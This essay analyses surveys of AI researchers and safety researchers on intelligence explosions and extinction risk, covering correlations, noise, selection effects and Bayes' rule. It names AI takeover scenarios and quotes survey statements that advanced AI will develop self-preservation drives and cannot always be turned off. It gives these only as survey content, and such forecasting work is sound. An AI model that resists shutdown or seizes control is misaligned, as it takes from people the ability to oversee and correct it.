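Only individual answers, not totals, can show whether the researchers who expect an intelligence explosion are the ones who worry about extinction. Grace and colleagues have put the anonymized answers from 2023 on the Open Science Framework, a public repository for research data. In their journal article, they don't correlate or cross-tabulate the explosion answers with the extinction answers, but they do compare some other answers person by person. For example, 59% of the respondents who thought bad outcomes more likely than good ones still gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance.

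The missing comparison between each respondent's answers on an intelligence explosion and on human extinction would be easy to run but hard to interpret. We can work out its likely precision, and the main things that could distort it, from the survey's design and the published averages.

### How many people answered both

The "extremely bad" question was the only one that respondents in 2023 couldn't skip, so anyone who rated the explosion argument and reached that question must have answered it. Overall, 97% of respondents answered it. At that rate, about 291 of the 299 people who rated the argument also gave a probability for an extremely bad outcome.

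For the three extinction wordings, the number depends on chance, since AI Impacts assigned them independently of the explosion questions. The any-cause wording got answers from 1,321 of the 2,778 respondents, or 48%, and 48% of 299 is 142. The same calculation gives the other expected numbers:

| Explosion question | Answers | Also "extremely bad" | Also any-cause | Also control | Also 100-year |
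|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | 299 | 291 | 142 | 71 | 70 |
| Speed-up | 298 | 290 | 142 | 71 | 70 |
| Superintelligence | 282 | 274 | 134 | 67 | 66 |

Chance could easily move the smaller numbers by ten or so. Anyone with the data can count the exact ones.

The earlier waves could add many people to this comparison. In the preprint of the 2023 results, Grace and colleagues list 386 answers to the argument question in 2022, 339 to the speed-up question and 371 to the superintelligence question. That makes 1,096 answers from 738 respondents, so many people in that wave must have answered more than one of these questions. If the answers came from the 559 people who reached the "extremely bad" question, each gave about two on average, which suggests that AI Impacts gave most respondents two of the three questions. The 2016 numbers fit this pattern.

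Of the 738 people who took the 2022 survey, 386 rated the argument and 559 answered the "extremely bad" question, so at least 207 must have done both. The true number is probably much higher, since the two questions came one after the other. With the 232 people who rated the argument in 2016, the three waves together might include 800 or 900 people who answered both questions.

Some respondents also explained their answers. AI Impacts mentions that it gave a random subset extra comment boxes, and that getting one box was correlated with getting another. If the same people tended to get them throughout the survey, a few dozen respondents may have written down their reasons on both the intelligence explosion and human extinction.

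### How precise the comparison would be

A *correlation coefficient* measures how closely two sets of answers go together. It is 1 if they lie on a rising straight line, –1 if they lie on a falling one, and 0 if there is no linear relationship. For n people and a true correlation near zero, its 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 / √(n – 3).

The margin is 0.12 with 290 people, 0.17 with 142, and 0.24 with 71. The control wording alone could therefore easily show a correlation of 0.2 even if the two beliefs were unrelated. A better method is to calculate the correlation separately for each of the three wordings and average the results, giving larger groups more weight. This uses about 284 people and brings the margin back to 0.12.

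The margin of error is also large in percentage points. Of the 142 people who got both the any-cause wording and the argument question, probably about 41 called the argument likely or quite likely, and about 67 called it unlikely or quite unlikely. Answers to the any-cause wording had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 23 points, so the difference between the two groups' mean extinction estimates would have a margin of error of about 9 points. If the first group averaged 20% and the second 13%, the difference could still be due to chance.

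Trying many comparisons can also produce an apparent link by chance. The three explosion questions produce five answers, because two of them have both a two-year and a thirty-year version, and there are four questions about extinction or extremely bad outcomes. Pairing each of the five with each of the four gives 20 correlations. Even if no link exists, about one of the 20 should fall outside its 95% margin, and someone who reported only that one could make it look like strong evidence.

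### How strong a correlation to expect

A respondent who thinks that all the extinction risk comes from an intelligence explosion must give an extinction estimate of P(D|E) × P(E), the probability of extinction given an explosion times the probability of an explosion. Researchers also disagree about P(D|E), so the correlation between the two answers would be below 1 even if every researcher thought this way.

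Suppose that people's conditional probabilities have nothing to do with how likely they think an explosion is. The correlation between P(E) and P(D) is then

r = (mean P(D|E) – mean P(D|not E)) × SD of P(E) / SD of P(D),

where SD stands for standard deviation. If everybody in a band of the argument question held the view at its midpoint, the 2023 answers had a mean of 44% and a standard deviation of about 26 points. For the three extinction wordings together, the mean was 16.6% and the standard deviation about 24 points. Treating the rating of the argument as P(E), which is generous, gives these results:

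| View that researchers hold on average | Catastrophe if there is an explosion | Catastrophe if there isn't | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All risk through an explosion | 38% | 0% | 0.41 |
| Explosion makes catastrophe four times as likely | 29% | 7% | 0.23 |
| Explosion makes no difference | 17% | 17% | 0 |

Even if every respondent thought that AI could cause a catastrophe only through an intelligence explosion, the correlation between the two answers would be about 0.4, because most of the variation in extinction estimates would come from disagreement about how dangerous an explosion is. A correlation of 0.2 in the data would therefore not show that the two beliefs have little to do with each other.

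About 284 people would be enough to distinguish the first row from the last, and usually enough to detect the middle row if the answers are reliable.

### Unreliable answers

The *reliability* of an answer is the share of its variation between people that comes from real differences of opinion. The rest is noise, for example because a respondent misread the question or would have picked another number on another day. Noise weakens any correlation:

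observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first answer × reliability of second answer).

This is the *attenuation formula*. If the true correlation is 0.5 and the two reliabilities are 0.6 and 0.7, the observed correlation is 0.5 × √(0.6 × 0.7), or about 0.32.

The expected correlations of 0.41 and 0.23 also need correcting for noise in the explosion answers. The standard deviation of 24 points already includes noise in the extinction estimates. If the reliability of the explosion answers is 0.6, the expected correlations fall to 0.25 and 0.14. With a margin of error of 0.12, the first would still be distinguishable from zero, but the second might not be, and the data could hardly distinguish the two correlations.

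The large differences between wordings, such as the decades between the forecasts for tasks and for occupations, don't show how reliable the answers are. A wording that raises everyone's answer by ten points changes the mean but not the correlation between the two answers. Noise affects that correlation only if it changes how respondents compare with each other.

Comparing the same person's answers to two similar questions would be more informative. Nearly everyone in the 2023 survey answered both the "extremely bad" question and a version of the extinction question. But the correlation between these answers would probably understate their reliability, because some people had good reasons to answer the two questions differently. For the explosion answers, the comparison would have to use the 2016 and 2022 surveys, in which many respondents answered two explosion questions. If people who thought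 the explosion argument was likely correct answered the speed-up question much like everyone else, there would be little point in correlating either answer with anything else.

One can also use the formula in reverse and divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. This makes the estimate larger but no more certain, because the margin of error grows by the same factor. With reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, an observed correlation of 0.14 with a margin of error of 0.12 becomes 0.22 with a margin of 0.19.

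The formula also assumes that the noise in one answer is unrelated to the noise in the other. But a respondent's mood during the survey may push both answers in the same direction, and noise can then strengthen the correlation.

### Bands, zeros and high numbers

The argument question allows only five answers, each covering a band of values, but this reduces the correlation only slightly. If respondents are spread evenly within each band, the reduction is about 2%, for example from 0.41 to 0.40.

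The answer bands are a bigger problem for checking individual respondents. That check relies on the fact that a catastrophe that requires an intelligence explosion can't be more likely than the explosion itself. "Quite unlikely" covers every probability from 0% to 20%, so if a respondent chooses that answer and puts extinction at 15%, readers can't tell whether she has exceeded the limit.

The speed-up question is better for this purpose because respondents answer it with an exact percentage and, like the "extremely bad" question, it is conditional on HLMI. About 290 people answered both. A consistent respondent who gave an extremely bad outcome a higher probability than a dramatic speed-up within thirty years must think that such an outcome could happen without a speed-up by then. Counting these respondents doesn't require calculating a correlation. There are probably few of them, since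 the two medians are far apart, and giving an extremely bad outcome a probability no higher than that of a speed-up is compatible with any view about an intelligence explosion.

A quarter of respondents in 2022 gave an extremely bad outcome a 0% chance, but some of them may not have considered it impossible. AI Impacts's questionnaire that year had five boxes that already contained a 0, with a running total that had to reach 100. A respondent who typed 60 into one box and 40 into another therefore gave three zeros without typing any, and some may have stopped simply because the total was right. Grace also suspects that many answers of 0% and 1% stand for tiny fractions of a percent. The difference hardly affects a mean, but it matters in any analysis that uses logarithms, because 0.1% and 0.0001% are far apart on a logarithmic scale and zero has no logarithm.

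The few respondents who give high probabilities would strongly affect the correlation. In 2023, one in ten respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 25% chance, which suggests about 29 of the 291. In the group of 71 who got the control wording, one researcher who ticks "Quite likely" and writes 100% for extinction raises the correlation by about 0.08, and three such researchers could make the two answers look related. An analyst can limit this effect by correlating the ranks of the answers, or by comparing how many people in each band gave extinction at least a 10% chance.

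Some respondents may also give high numbers whatever the question. Someone who uses 50% to mean "no idea" might give that answer for both a speed-up and extinction without seeing any connection between them. Some respondents seem to have used numbers oddly elsewhere in the survey too. When Grace and colleagues asked how much less progress there would have been with, for example, half the funding or half the researchers, they got many more answers of exactly 0% and 100% than they expected, and they suspect that some people misunderstood the question.

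Such habits can affect some pairs of questions more than others. The speed-up and extinction questions both ask for a percentage in an empty box, so a preference for high numbers would raise both answers. The argument question uses verbal labels, and the percentages for the five outcomes must add up to 100%, so nobody can give a high number for all of them. If the answers were strongly related in the first pair and unrelated in the second, habit would be a plausible explanation.

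But the five-outcome question invites a habit of its own. Some people spread their 100% over all the boxes while others keep to the middle. In 2023, 64% gave at least something to both "extremely good" and "extremely bad". If the people who spread their answers widely also tend to tick high bands for bold arguments, they will seem to believe that an explosion makes both extremes likelier. That is one of the views the comparison should test, and it would be hard to distinguish from a style of answering. (Women, who made up about one in ten of those invited, tended to give lower probabilities to both extremes, so gender could contribute a little to the same pattern.)

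### Question order and participation

In the 2022 questionnaire, the explosion questions came directly before the "extremely bad" question. A researcher who had just agreed that progress could become ten times faster may then have given more probability to extreme effects of HLMI on humanity than she otherwise would have. The explosion questions may have reminded her of something relevant, or she may have wanted to sound consistent. The questions that mentioned extinction came many questions later, near the end.

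This complicates the test for shared reasons, in which the link with the "extremely bad" question should be weaker than the link with the extinction wordings. The order of the questions in 2022 may have strengthened the first link. In 2023 AI Impacts changed the order and had a randomly chosen half of the respondents rate everyday risks such as misinformation before any question mentioned extinction. An analyst could therefore check whether rating those risks first made a difference.

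Who chooses to respond can also distort the link between the two answers, but less predictably than it distorts the level of worry. Suppose that half of all researchers expect an explosion, that 40% are worried about extinction, and that the two views are unrelated. Researchers with neither view answer the survey 10% of the time, and everyone else, being more interested in the subject, answers 20% of the time. Among respondents, 40% of those who expect an explosion are worried, compared with 57% of those who don't. The survey would show a negative link that doesn't exist among researchers as a whole.

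Now suppose that each view separately doubles the response rate, so that people who hold both respond 40% of the time. Then 57% of respondents in both groups are worried, and the survey correctly shows no link, although it overstates how many researchers are worried. Showing that worried people are overrepresented therefore isn't enough to show that the comparison is wrong.

A small group with strong views on both subjects may be a more realistic concern. AI Impacts says people in the AI safety community are often enthusiastic about the survey, and a handful wrote to check that interested colleagues had received an invitation. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, which AI Impacts treats as a rough upper limit on the community's share of respondents.

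Even a tenth of the sample can affect the correlation between the two answers. Suppose that tenth gives the intelligence explosion argument 70% and extinction 40% on average, everyone else gives 41% and 14%, and the answers are uncorrelated within each group. The overall means are then 44% and 16.6%, as in the survey, and the correlation is 0.11. One might observe a correlation about this large if the average researcher thought an explosion made catastrophe four times as likely.

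### Prior thought and region

Anything that affects both answers can create a correlation between them. The most obvious candidate is how much a respondent has thought about advanced AI, since someone who has read about the subject has probably seen arguments for expecting an intelligence explosion and arguments for expecting human extinction in the same places.

AI Impacts asked respondents how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, with options from "Very little" ("I can't remember thinking about this") to "A great deal" ("This has been a particular interest of mine"). On the three wordings of the extinction question, the median answer was moderately higher among people who chose one of the two highest options (9%) than among those who chose one of the two lowest (5%).

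Two consecutive tables in the journal article's appendix contradict each other on the "extremely bad" question. In the first, 71% of respondents who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome a probability above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. In the second, the median answer of the group that had thought more was 5%. If 71% of that group answered above 10%, its median must also be above 10%.

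The 71% also doesn't fit the survey totals. Based on the group sizes in the first table, about 790 people who had thought a lot and 210 who had thought little would have answered above 10%, roughly 1,000 in all. Only about 1,020 people in the whole survey gave 10% or more, which would leave about 20 of the roughly 970 respondents who had thought a moderate amount or didn't say.

I suspect that someone swapped the 71% with the 41% in the same table, which is given as the share of the thoughtful group who put more than 10% on an *extremely good* outcome. If so, and if "more than 10%" means "at least 10%", the figures agree with the medians and the totals. The comparison between the groups on extremely bad outcomes would then be 41% against 34%, instead of 71% against 34%. This is only a guess, and until someone checks it against the individual answers, the table is not evidence that people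 who have thought a lot are far more worried.

Prior thought could explain a correlation only if it also affected the explosion answers. Grace and colleagues compare groups of respondents on the date of HLMI, its long-run impact and extinction, but not on the explosion questions. The effect could go in either direction, since reading about the subject may convince people that a feedback loop is plausible or show them why it might stall.

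An analyst could compare only respondents who have thought about the subject equally much. If the link between the two answers disappeared within each group, prior thought would seem to explain it. But Grace and colleagues point out that people may think a lot about AI *because* they are worried. If a researcher becomes convinced of an explosion, then worries, and then reads everything she can find, her reading is a result of her belief and worry. Comparing her only with other avid readers would remove part of the link the analyst wants to measure.

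Region is probably less important, although respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner and gave higher extinction estimates. They made up 39% of the respondents in the regional breakdown of HLMI forecasts. Even if their answers were 10 points higher than everyone else's on the explosion argument and 5 points higher on extinction, this would produce a correlation of only about 0.02.

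The regional difference also depends on the question. The median for the "extremely bad" outcome was 5% for respondents from both Asia and North America, while the median for "extremely good" was 15% for Asia and 10% for North America. A comparison that used only the extinction wordings might make the Asian-educated researchers seem more worried, although they look more hopeful on the question about outcomes.

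### What even a clean correlation would leave open

Suppose the answers were perfectly reliable, everybody took part and no third variable interfered. The correlation would still describe differences between people, while P(D|E) describes what one person thinks would follow from an explosion. Four imaginary researchers show how far these can diverge:

| Researcher | Explosion credence | Catastrophe if there is an explosion | Catastrophe if there isn't | Extinction estimate |
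|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farah | 20% | 30% | 5% | 10% |
| George | 80% | 12% | 2% | 10% |
| Hana | 20% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Ivan | 80% | 16% | 16% | 16% |

Suppose two respondents, Farah and George, both think an intelligence explosion would make a catastrophe six times as likely. George thinks an explosion is much more probable than Farah does but less dangerous, perhaps because he has more faith in the people who would manage it, and their extinction estimates are the same. If all respondents answered like Farah or George, belief in an explosion would not correlate with extinction estimates, even though evidence against an explosion should lower everyone's estimate.

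Suppose two respondents, Hana and Ivan, both think an intelligence explosion would make no difference to the risk of human extinction. Ivan expects more of AI than Hana does in every respect, so he gives higher numbers to both questions. If every respondent answered like one of these two, the answers to the two questions would be perfectly correlated. Yet proof that an explosion is impossible should not change either Hana's or Ivan's extinction estimate.

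The expected correlations of 0.41 and 0.23 avoid this problem only because they rest on the assumption that respondents' conditional probabilities are unrelated to their credence in an intelligence explosion. The survey can't test that assumption because it doesn't collect the conditional probabilities.

A correlation between the two answers would not show which belief came first. One researcher may conclude that an intelligence explosion is likely and then start to worry about extinction. Another may already be worried, for instance because of a colleague's warnings, and find an explosion more plausible as a result. Both would give high answers to both questions.

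The 2023 survey gave explosion questions to a random subset of respondents and put the extinction questions at the end, which allows a modest test of whether thinking about an explosion raises extinction estimates. About 830 of those who gave an extinction estimate had answered an explosion question first, and about 1,800 hadn't. The difference between the two groups' means would have a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. If the first group's estimates were clearly higher, that would indicate that thinking about an explosion makes researchers more worried, at least briefly. The effect should be largest among the 299 who read the argument, since the other two explosion questions contain no reasoning. Similar estimates in both groups would be weaker evidence of no effect, because people who work in AI may have considered an explosion long before the survey.

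## Surveys of AI safety researchers

ESPAI included no question about how dangerous an intelligence explosion would be. AI safety researchers, who study how advanced AI could go badly wrong and how to prevent it, seem better placed to answer, since many of them already know the arguments about takeoff speed. They have answered several surveys about catastrophe, but these are far smaller than ESPAI and include surprisingly few questions about takeoff speed.

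### Two questions about a worse future

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI, sent a survey to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. Most of them worked at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, the funder Open Philanthropy, or two university groups in Oxford and Berkeley. Of those surveyed, 44 replied, or about 38% (Bensinger 2021, *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*).

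Respondents estimated the probability that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" for each of two reasons: humanity not doing enough technical safety research, and AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted. The median estimates were 20% for the first and 30% for the second, and the means were about 30% and 40%. One respondent answered about 2% to both questions, and another answered 98% and 96%.

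These numbers are much higher than the ESPAI medians of 5% or 10%, but they measure more than extinction. A future can be far better than the present and still drastically worse than it could have been. One respondent answered 20% to both questions as a compromise between counting such futures and counting only terrible ones, and would have answered lower for the terrible ones alone.

Bensinger asked for two probabilities and let respondents add their affiliation, their kind of work and any comments, but didn't ask about takeoff speed. In a comment, one respondent who put 50% on both questions expected something close to an intelligence explosion, in which AI becomes able to stand in for a clever human at little cost, governments run many copies as researchers, and science accelerates massively. The dangers this respondent listed were individuals who misuse powerful AI early on and inventions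 such as a happiness drug that everybody ends up taking, not a superintelligence that seizes control. A single comment can't show how common this combination of views is in the field.

With so few respondents, the results depend heavily on who replied. Five of the 27 people who named an employer worked at MIRI, and their mean answer to the second question was 80%, compared with 28% for people who named another employer. The responses also fell short of a prediction Bensinger made in 2017, that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organizations would give a probability above 10% to a claim close to his first question. Among the technical and strategy researchers who replied from those organizations, 11 of 19 (58%) did. He thinks opinion had partly shifted since 2017, but also that the result casts some doubt on his original estimate.

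### Five ways to a catastrophe

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) came closer to measuring views on speed. In August 2020 the researchers contacted 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied (56%). Respondents were asked to assume that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and to estimate the probability that it had happened through each of five scenarios or in some other way.

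| Scenario | What happens | Does it require a rapid jump in AI's abilities? |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | A single AI with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of dominating the world | Yes |
| *What failure looks like*, part 2 | Several AIs that training has accidentally taught to seek influence fail catastrophically once they are capable enough | No |
| *What failure looks like*, part 1 | AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure, and people permanently lose some influence over the future | No |
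| War | Developments in AI make a war between humans far worse | No |
| Misuse | Somebody deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe | No |

The second and third scenarios are the "bang" and the "whimper" from Christiano's post, and the first comes from Bostrom's book. (Bostrom describes many scenarios in *Superintelligence*, and Clarke and colleagues later thought it a mistake to name this one after the whole book.)

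No scenario was clearly rated the most likely. The medians for the five named scenarios were between 10% and 12.5%, and "other scenarios" had the highest median, 20%. On average, respondents attributed 16% of the danger to "Superintelligence", which had received by far the most study. The median respondent assigned 50% to the first three scenarios together, in which AI systems with the wrong goals take over, and the rest to war, misuse and everything else.

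Respondents disagreed a good deal. A quarter of them gave "Superintelligence" 5% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. Every scenario got 70% or more from at least one respondent. Answers for "Superintelligence" differed from their mean by 13 percentage points on average, compared with about 28 points if respondents had been completely polarized, with six equal groups each certain of a different option.

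Clarke and colleagues also point out that 96% of respondents gave at least one scenario a probability of 10% or less, and 64% did so for at least three. These figures alone don't show that respondents disagreed with each other, since everybody could have thought the same three scenarios unlikely. The similar medians are evidence against this, because a scenario that everybody dismissed would have had a much lower median than the others.

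Respondents' median confidence in their answers was 2 on a scale from 0 ("completely uncertain, I selected my answers randomly") to 6 (as certain as about the odds of a fair die roll).

Of the respondents, 69% said they had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence" since their first year in the field. Clarke and colleagues warn that these people may simply have come to think that another catastrophe would happen first, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean they find an intelligence explosion less likely. For example, someone who finds a fast takeoff as plausible as ever might lower her estimate because she has started to worry about war.

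The survey's definition of a catastrophe "due to AI" was also unusually wide. It covered any catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, using or governing AI differently. A reader noticed that this seems to include a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-behaved AI would have prevented if somebody had built one in time. Clarke and colleagues confirmed that they had meant to include such cases and should have said so clearly, and one respondent remembered being unsure about them. Respondents who counted them had more catastrophes to divide among the scenarios, and so less reason to give a large share to "Superintelligence".

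The same 75 people also estimated the overall chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI. The median was 10% and the mean 23%, well below the answers to Bensinger's second question, even though this question included war and misuse. Only one of the 43 people who named an employer worked at MIRI, which probably explains part of the gap. The answer format may also explain part of it. Bensinger's respondents could give any number, while these respondents chose from a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which could have made low answers seem more normal.

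### Turning the probability around

The average respondent attributed about a sixth of the danger to "Superintelligence". Even if this is accurate, an intelligence explosion could still be very dangerous. The estimate is the probability of that scenario given that a catastrophe occurs, and it doesn't measure how likely an explosion would be to cause one.

The two can be very different. Driving the wrong way on a motorway is dangerous, but it causes only a small share of road deaths because few people do it.

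With E for an intelligence explosion and D for the catastrophe, *Bayes' rule* connects the two probabilities:

P(D|E) = P(E|D) × P(D) / P(E).

Take an imaginary respondent who puts the overall chance of a catastrophe at 10%, and thinks that 20% of catastrophes would come with an explosion. Out of 1,000 possible futures, 100 end in catastrophe, and 20 of those involve an explosion. To find P(D|E), we need to know how many of the 1,000 futures involve an explosion at all, with or without a catastrophe. The survey results don't include that number. The answer depends on it completely:

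| P(E) | Futures with an explosion | P(D\|E) | P(D\|not E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 20 in 50 = 40% | 80 in 950 = 8% |
| 20% | 200 | 20 in 200 = 10% | 80 in 800 = 10% |
| 50% | 500 | 20 in 500 = 4% | 80 in 500 = 16% |

The respondent gives the same answers about catastrophe in every row. But in the first row she thinks an explosion would make a catastrophe nearly five times as likely, in the second that it would make no difference, and in the third that it would make a catastrophe less likely. An explosion raises the risk only if it is more common in futures with a catastrophe than in all futures, that is, if P(E|D) is greater than P(E).

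A researcher who gives "Superintelligence" a low share may think an explosion is very unlikely, or may think it is likely and fairly safe. Evidence that an explosion had begun would alarm a researcher with the first view but might relieve one with the second.

There is another gap between the survey and P(D|E). P(E|D) covers every catastrophe that comes with an explosion, and "Superintelligence" is only one kind. Two countries might go to war because one of them is about to win a race to automate AI research. Several companies might go through an explosion at the same time, which doesn't fit a scenario with a single dominant AI. (The mismatch also goes the other way, because the AI's rapid rise in the scenario needn't involve a feedback loop.)

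If the 20% in the example covers only "Superintelligence", and the respondent expects half of all other catastrophes to involve an explosion too, then P(E|D) is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 60%. If she gives an explosion a 50% chance, P(D|E) is 0.6 × 0.1 / 0.5 = 12%, and P(D|not E) is 8%. Her answers then imply that an explosion would make a catastrophe 1.5 times as likely, whereas the uncorrected figures in the last row of the table implied that it would make people safer.

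A repeat of the survey would therefore need only two more questions, one about how likely a rapid jump is and one about what share of the catastrophes in the other scenarios would involve one. The existing answers already set a lower limit on the probability of a rapid jump. For example, someone who gives a catastrophe a 10% chance and assigns 20% of that to the "Superintelligence" scenario must give a rapid jump at least a 2% chance.

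### Familiarity with safety concepts

The most recent of the three surveys, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), covered 111 AI experts, about 10% of the 1,090 people contacted. Most of those contacted had published at the NeurIPS conference, and others were doctoral students or contacts on LinkedIn. Two thirds of the respondents were academics and a sixth worked in industry. Only about ten were safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship programme in Cambridge that Field also belonged to.

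Respondents rated how well they knew eight technical terms, four from machine learning and four from AI safety. They also said how much they agreed with nine statements, before and after reading a short text. Despite the title, Field reports no probabilities of catastrophe.

The answers formed two clusters. In the "AI as controllable tool" cluster, respondents agreed that AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. In the "AI as uncontrollable agent" cluster, respondents expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself and thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The table's last column gives the correlation between agreement with each statement and familiarity with instrumental convergence (the idea that nearly any goal gives an AI reasons to seek resources).

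| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Correlation with familiarity |
|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | –0.19 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 43% | –0.23 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | –0.30 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge | 51% | 0.17 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 0.09 |

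Field describes the clusters as two distinct worldviews, which seems too strong to me. Since 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought such risks were overstated, at least 20% must have agreed with both statements, although the statements belong to opposite clusters. The two are compatible, because a person can believe that a risk deserves attention and that some people exaggerate it.

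Respondents were much less familiar with safety concepts than with machine learning. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it fairly well or better. The abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of the term. The less people knew about it, the more they tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated. Field calls the relationship strong and suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it.

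The correlations are weak, however. A correlation of –0.23 accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers, and with 111 people the margin of error is 0.19. Familiarity with the alignment problem, the best known of the four safety terms, had a correlation of only –0.10 with the same statement.

A handful of safety researchers could have produced most of the negative correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated. The safety researchers' average ratings are all multiples of one seventh, so probably only seven of them rated the statements. Their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.27 for academics. If about 85 people rated the statements, and these seven were two standard deviations more familiar with instrumental convergence than everyone else, they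 alone would create a correlation of about –0.2, even if familiarity and concern were unrelated among the others.

The reading experiment is a more direct test of whether exposure to the arguments makes people worry. Each respondent read one of four texts, chosen at random. Three warned about advanced technology, including one from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, an essay that predicts an intelligence explosion within a few years. The fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Concern rose slightly after reading, but the rise could be due to chance, and the four groups reacted similarly. This is only weak evidence against the idea that unfamiliarity causes scepticism, because just 87 people got past this part of the survey, about 22 per text, and a few minutes of reading is much less exposure than years of it.

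This survey defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems that are better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, which is roughly what the feedback loop in an intelligence explosion needs to start. Respondents said whether current methods could produce AGI and when people should build it, but not how fast progress would be afterwards. This was a missed opportunity to study belief in an intelligence explosion.

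The closest result is that people who agreed that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about" were more likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, with a correlation of 0.33. But the statement about AGI combines how far away it is with whether to worry about it, so it was bound to correlate with another statement about worry.

### Later surveys of the community

In 2024 the technology company AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals humans intend. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that most didn't expect AGI within five years, and that the answers about superintelligent AI over the same period looked similar. More than 60% supported pausing AI development or slowing it dramatically. The write-up doesn't give probabilities of extinction or cover takeoff speed.

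The raw answers are public, so anyone can check whether the respondents who expected superintelligence soon were also the ones who wanted a pause. This would test the link between wanting a pause and believing in short timelines, more than the link with believing in a fast takeoff. Respondents who expected both AGI and superintelligence within five years must think that superintelligence will follow AGI fairly quickly, but most respondents expected neither in that time, which is compatible with any view of takeoff speed.

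The internet forum LessWrong, where many of these ideas first circulated, surveys its readers roughly every year. Of the 558 people who took part in the 2023 census, only 82 gave AI as their field of work or study. The median year for a "singularity", a word that many people use for an intelligence explosion, was 2040. The median probability that humanity would reach 2100 without a catastrophe that kills more than 90% of people was 65%. These answers don't measure belief in an intelligence explosion or the estimated risk of extinction from AI. Respondents gave a date on the assumption that a singularity would happen, so someone who thought it had a 1% chance could still answer 2040, and the catastrophe could have any cause. The *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) describes its demographic data as "our best view into who's using the site", which is a fair description of what such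 a census can offer.

In a February 2026 survey, taken before a summit for leaders in work on existential risk, 59 attendees gave a median probability of 25% that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. Their median date for an even chance of AGI was 2033. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher probabilities of catastrophe, with a published correlation of –0.25 between the date and the risk. With 59 respondents, the margin of error is 0.26, so the correlation could be due to chance. An early date for AGI, like an early date for HLMI in ESPAI, also isn't the same as a fast takeoff.

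### A small field with shared reading

All these samples are small, and they are self-selected in a different way from ESPAI's. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a blog post about the scenario survey, repeats the worry that sceptics don't reply to surveys of AI experts. Among safety researchers, the selection happens much earlier, because people who find the subject stupid don't take the job, and even a perfect response rate wouldn't correct for that.

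The respondents also don't reach their opinions independently. Clarke and colleagues named three of their scenarios after a book and a blog post that they expected most respondents to know. In comments to AE Studio, alignment researchers described their field as small, insular and too dependent on a few influential thinkers. If thirty people think an intelligence explosion is both likely and deadly because they all found the same book convincing, their agreement is closer to one piece of evidence than to thirty.

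Colleagues can influence the answers researchers give as well as their opinions. Bensinger warns that some respondents knew he considered the risk high and may have adjusted their numbers to his. Pressure can also lower estimates. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of his results, *existential risk from ai survey results*, remembers feeling "a little uneasy" about giving genuine probabilities in a survey of alignment and strategy researchers in August 2020. Some people may also adjust to a consensus that doesn't exist. The alignment researchers in the AE Studio survey wrongly believed that their colleagues generally expected AGI within five years.

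Selection by worry can also hide the link between belief in an explosion and extinction estimates. For example, suppose all the risk came from an explosion, and people entered the field only if they put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% or more. Someone who gave an explosion an 80% chance would enter if she thought it had at least a 12.5% chance of ending in catastrophe. Someone who gave it a 20% chance would have to put that figure at 50% or more. Within the field, the people who doubted an explosion would happen would then be the ones who thought it most deadly. Their extinction estimates could be as high as everyone else's, so a survey might find no correlation between the two beliefs, even though every respondent's fear depended entirely on an explosion.

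## Questions that ask about the link directly

Selection distorts the link between the two beliefs because surveys compare respondents with each other. Selection matters less if each respondent estimates the chance of a catastrophe both with and without an intelligence explosion. The closest attempts at this are an eight-week project with 22 participants and a set of interviews with 25 researchers.

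### Four questions and a check

*Conditional elicitation* means asking people for probabilities on the assumption that something else is true. Here it takes four questions. The survey asks how likely an explosion is, how likely a catastrophe is if there is one, and how likely a catastrophe is if there isn't. Somewhere else in the questionnaire, it asks how likely a catastrophe is overall. By the identity for P(D), the first three answers determine the fourth, so anyone can check whether a respondent's answers fit together. Here are two imaginary respondents:

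| | Julia | Karim |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion, P(E) | 40% | 40% |
| Catastrophe if there is an explosion, P(D\|E) | 15% | 15% |
| Catastrophe if there isn't, P(D\|not E) | 5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe overall, calculated | 9% | 9% |
| Catastrophe overall, as stated | 9% | 20% |

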